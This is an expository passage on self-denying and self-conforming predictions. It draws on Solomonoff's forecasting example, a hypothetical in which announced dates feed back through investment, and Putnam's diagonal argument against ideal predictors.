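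A prediction is self-denying if people respond to it in a way that makes it false. Suppose an AI project will run out of control unless the government stops it, and the government will stop it only if the official forecast is that it will run out of control. Then either forecast would be wrong once published. With a self-conforming prediction, several different forecasts could each come true if published. In Solomonoff's example, one forecast is that many people will be hurt and another is that nobody will. He thought that the predicting machine would then need ethical guidelines, or that a person should decide which forecast to publish.

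Forecasts of a date have a milder version of this problem. Suppose that announcing an early end to ordinary growth attracts investment, which speeds up research. If someone announces 2050, ordinary growth ends in 2045. If they announce 2030, it ends in 2035, and if they announce 2040, it ends in 2040. Only 2040 is correct as a public forecast. Data from before the first announcement can't identify that year, because they contain no examples of how investors respond.

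Self-denying forecasts are closely related to Putnam's argument. He builds a sequence by computing the forecast at each step and making the next term the opposite. A government or a market can also do the opposite of a forecast once it is public, and more data and faster computers don't protect the forecast against this. The ideal predictor avoids this problem only because nobody can compute its forecasts, which also means that nobody could publish them.
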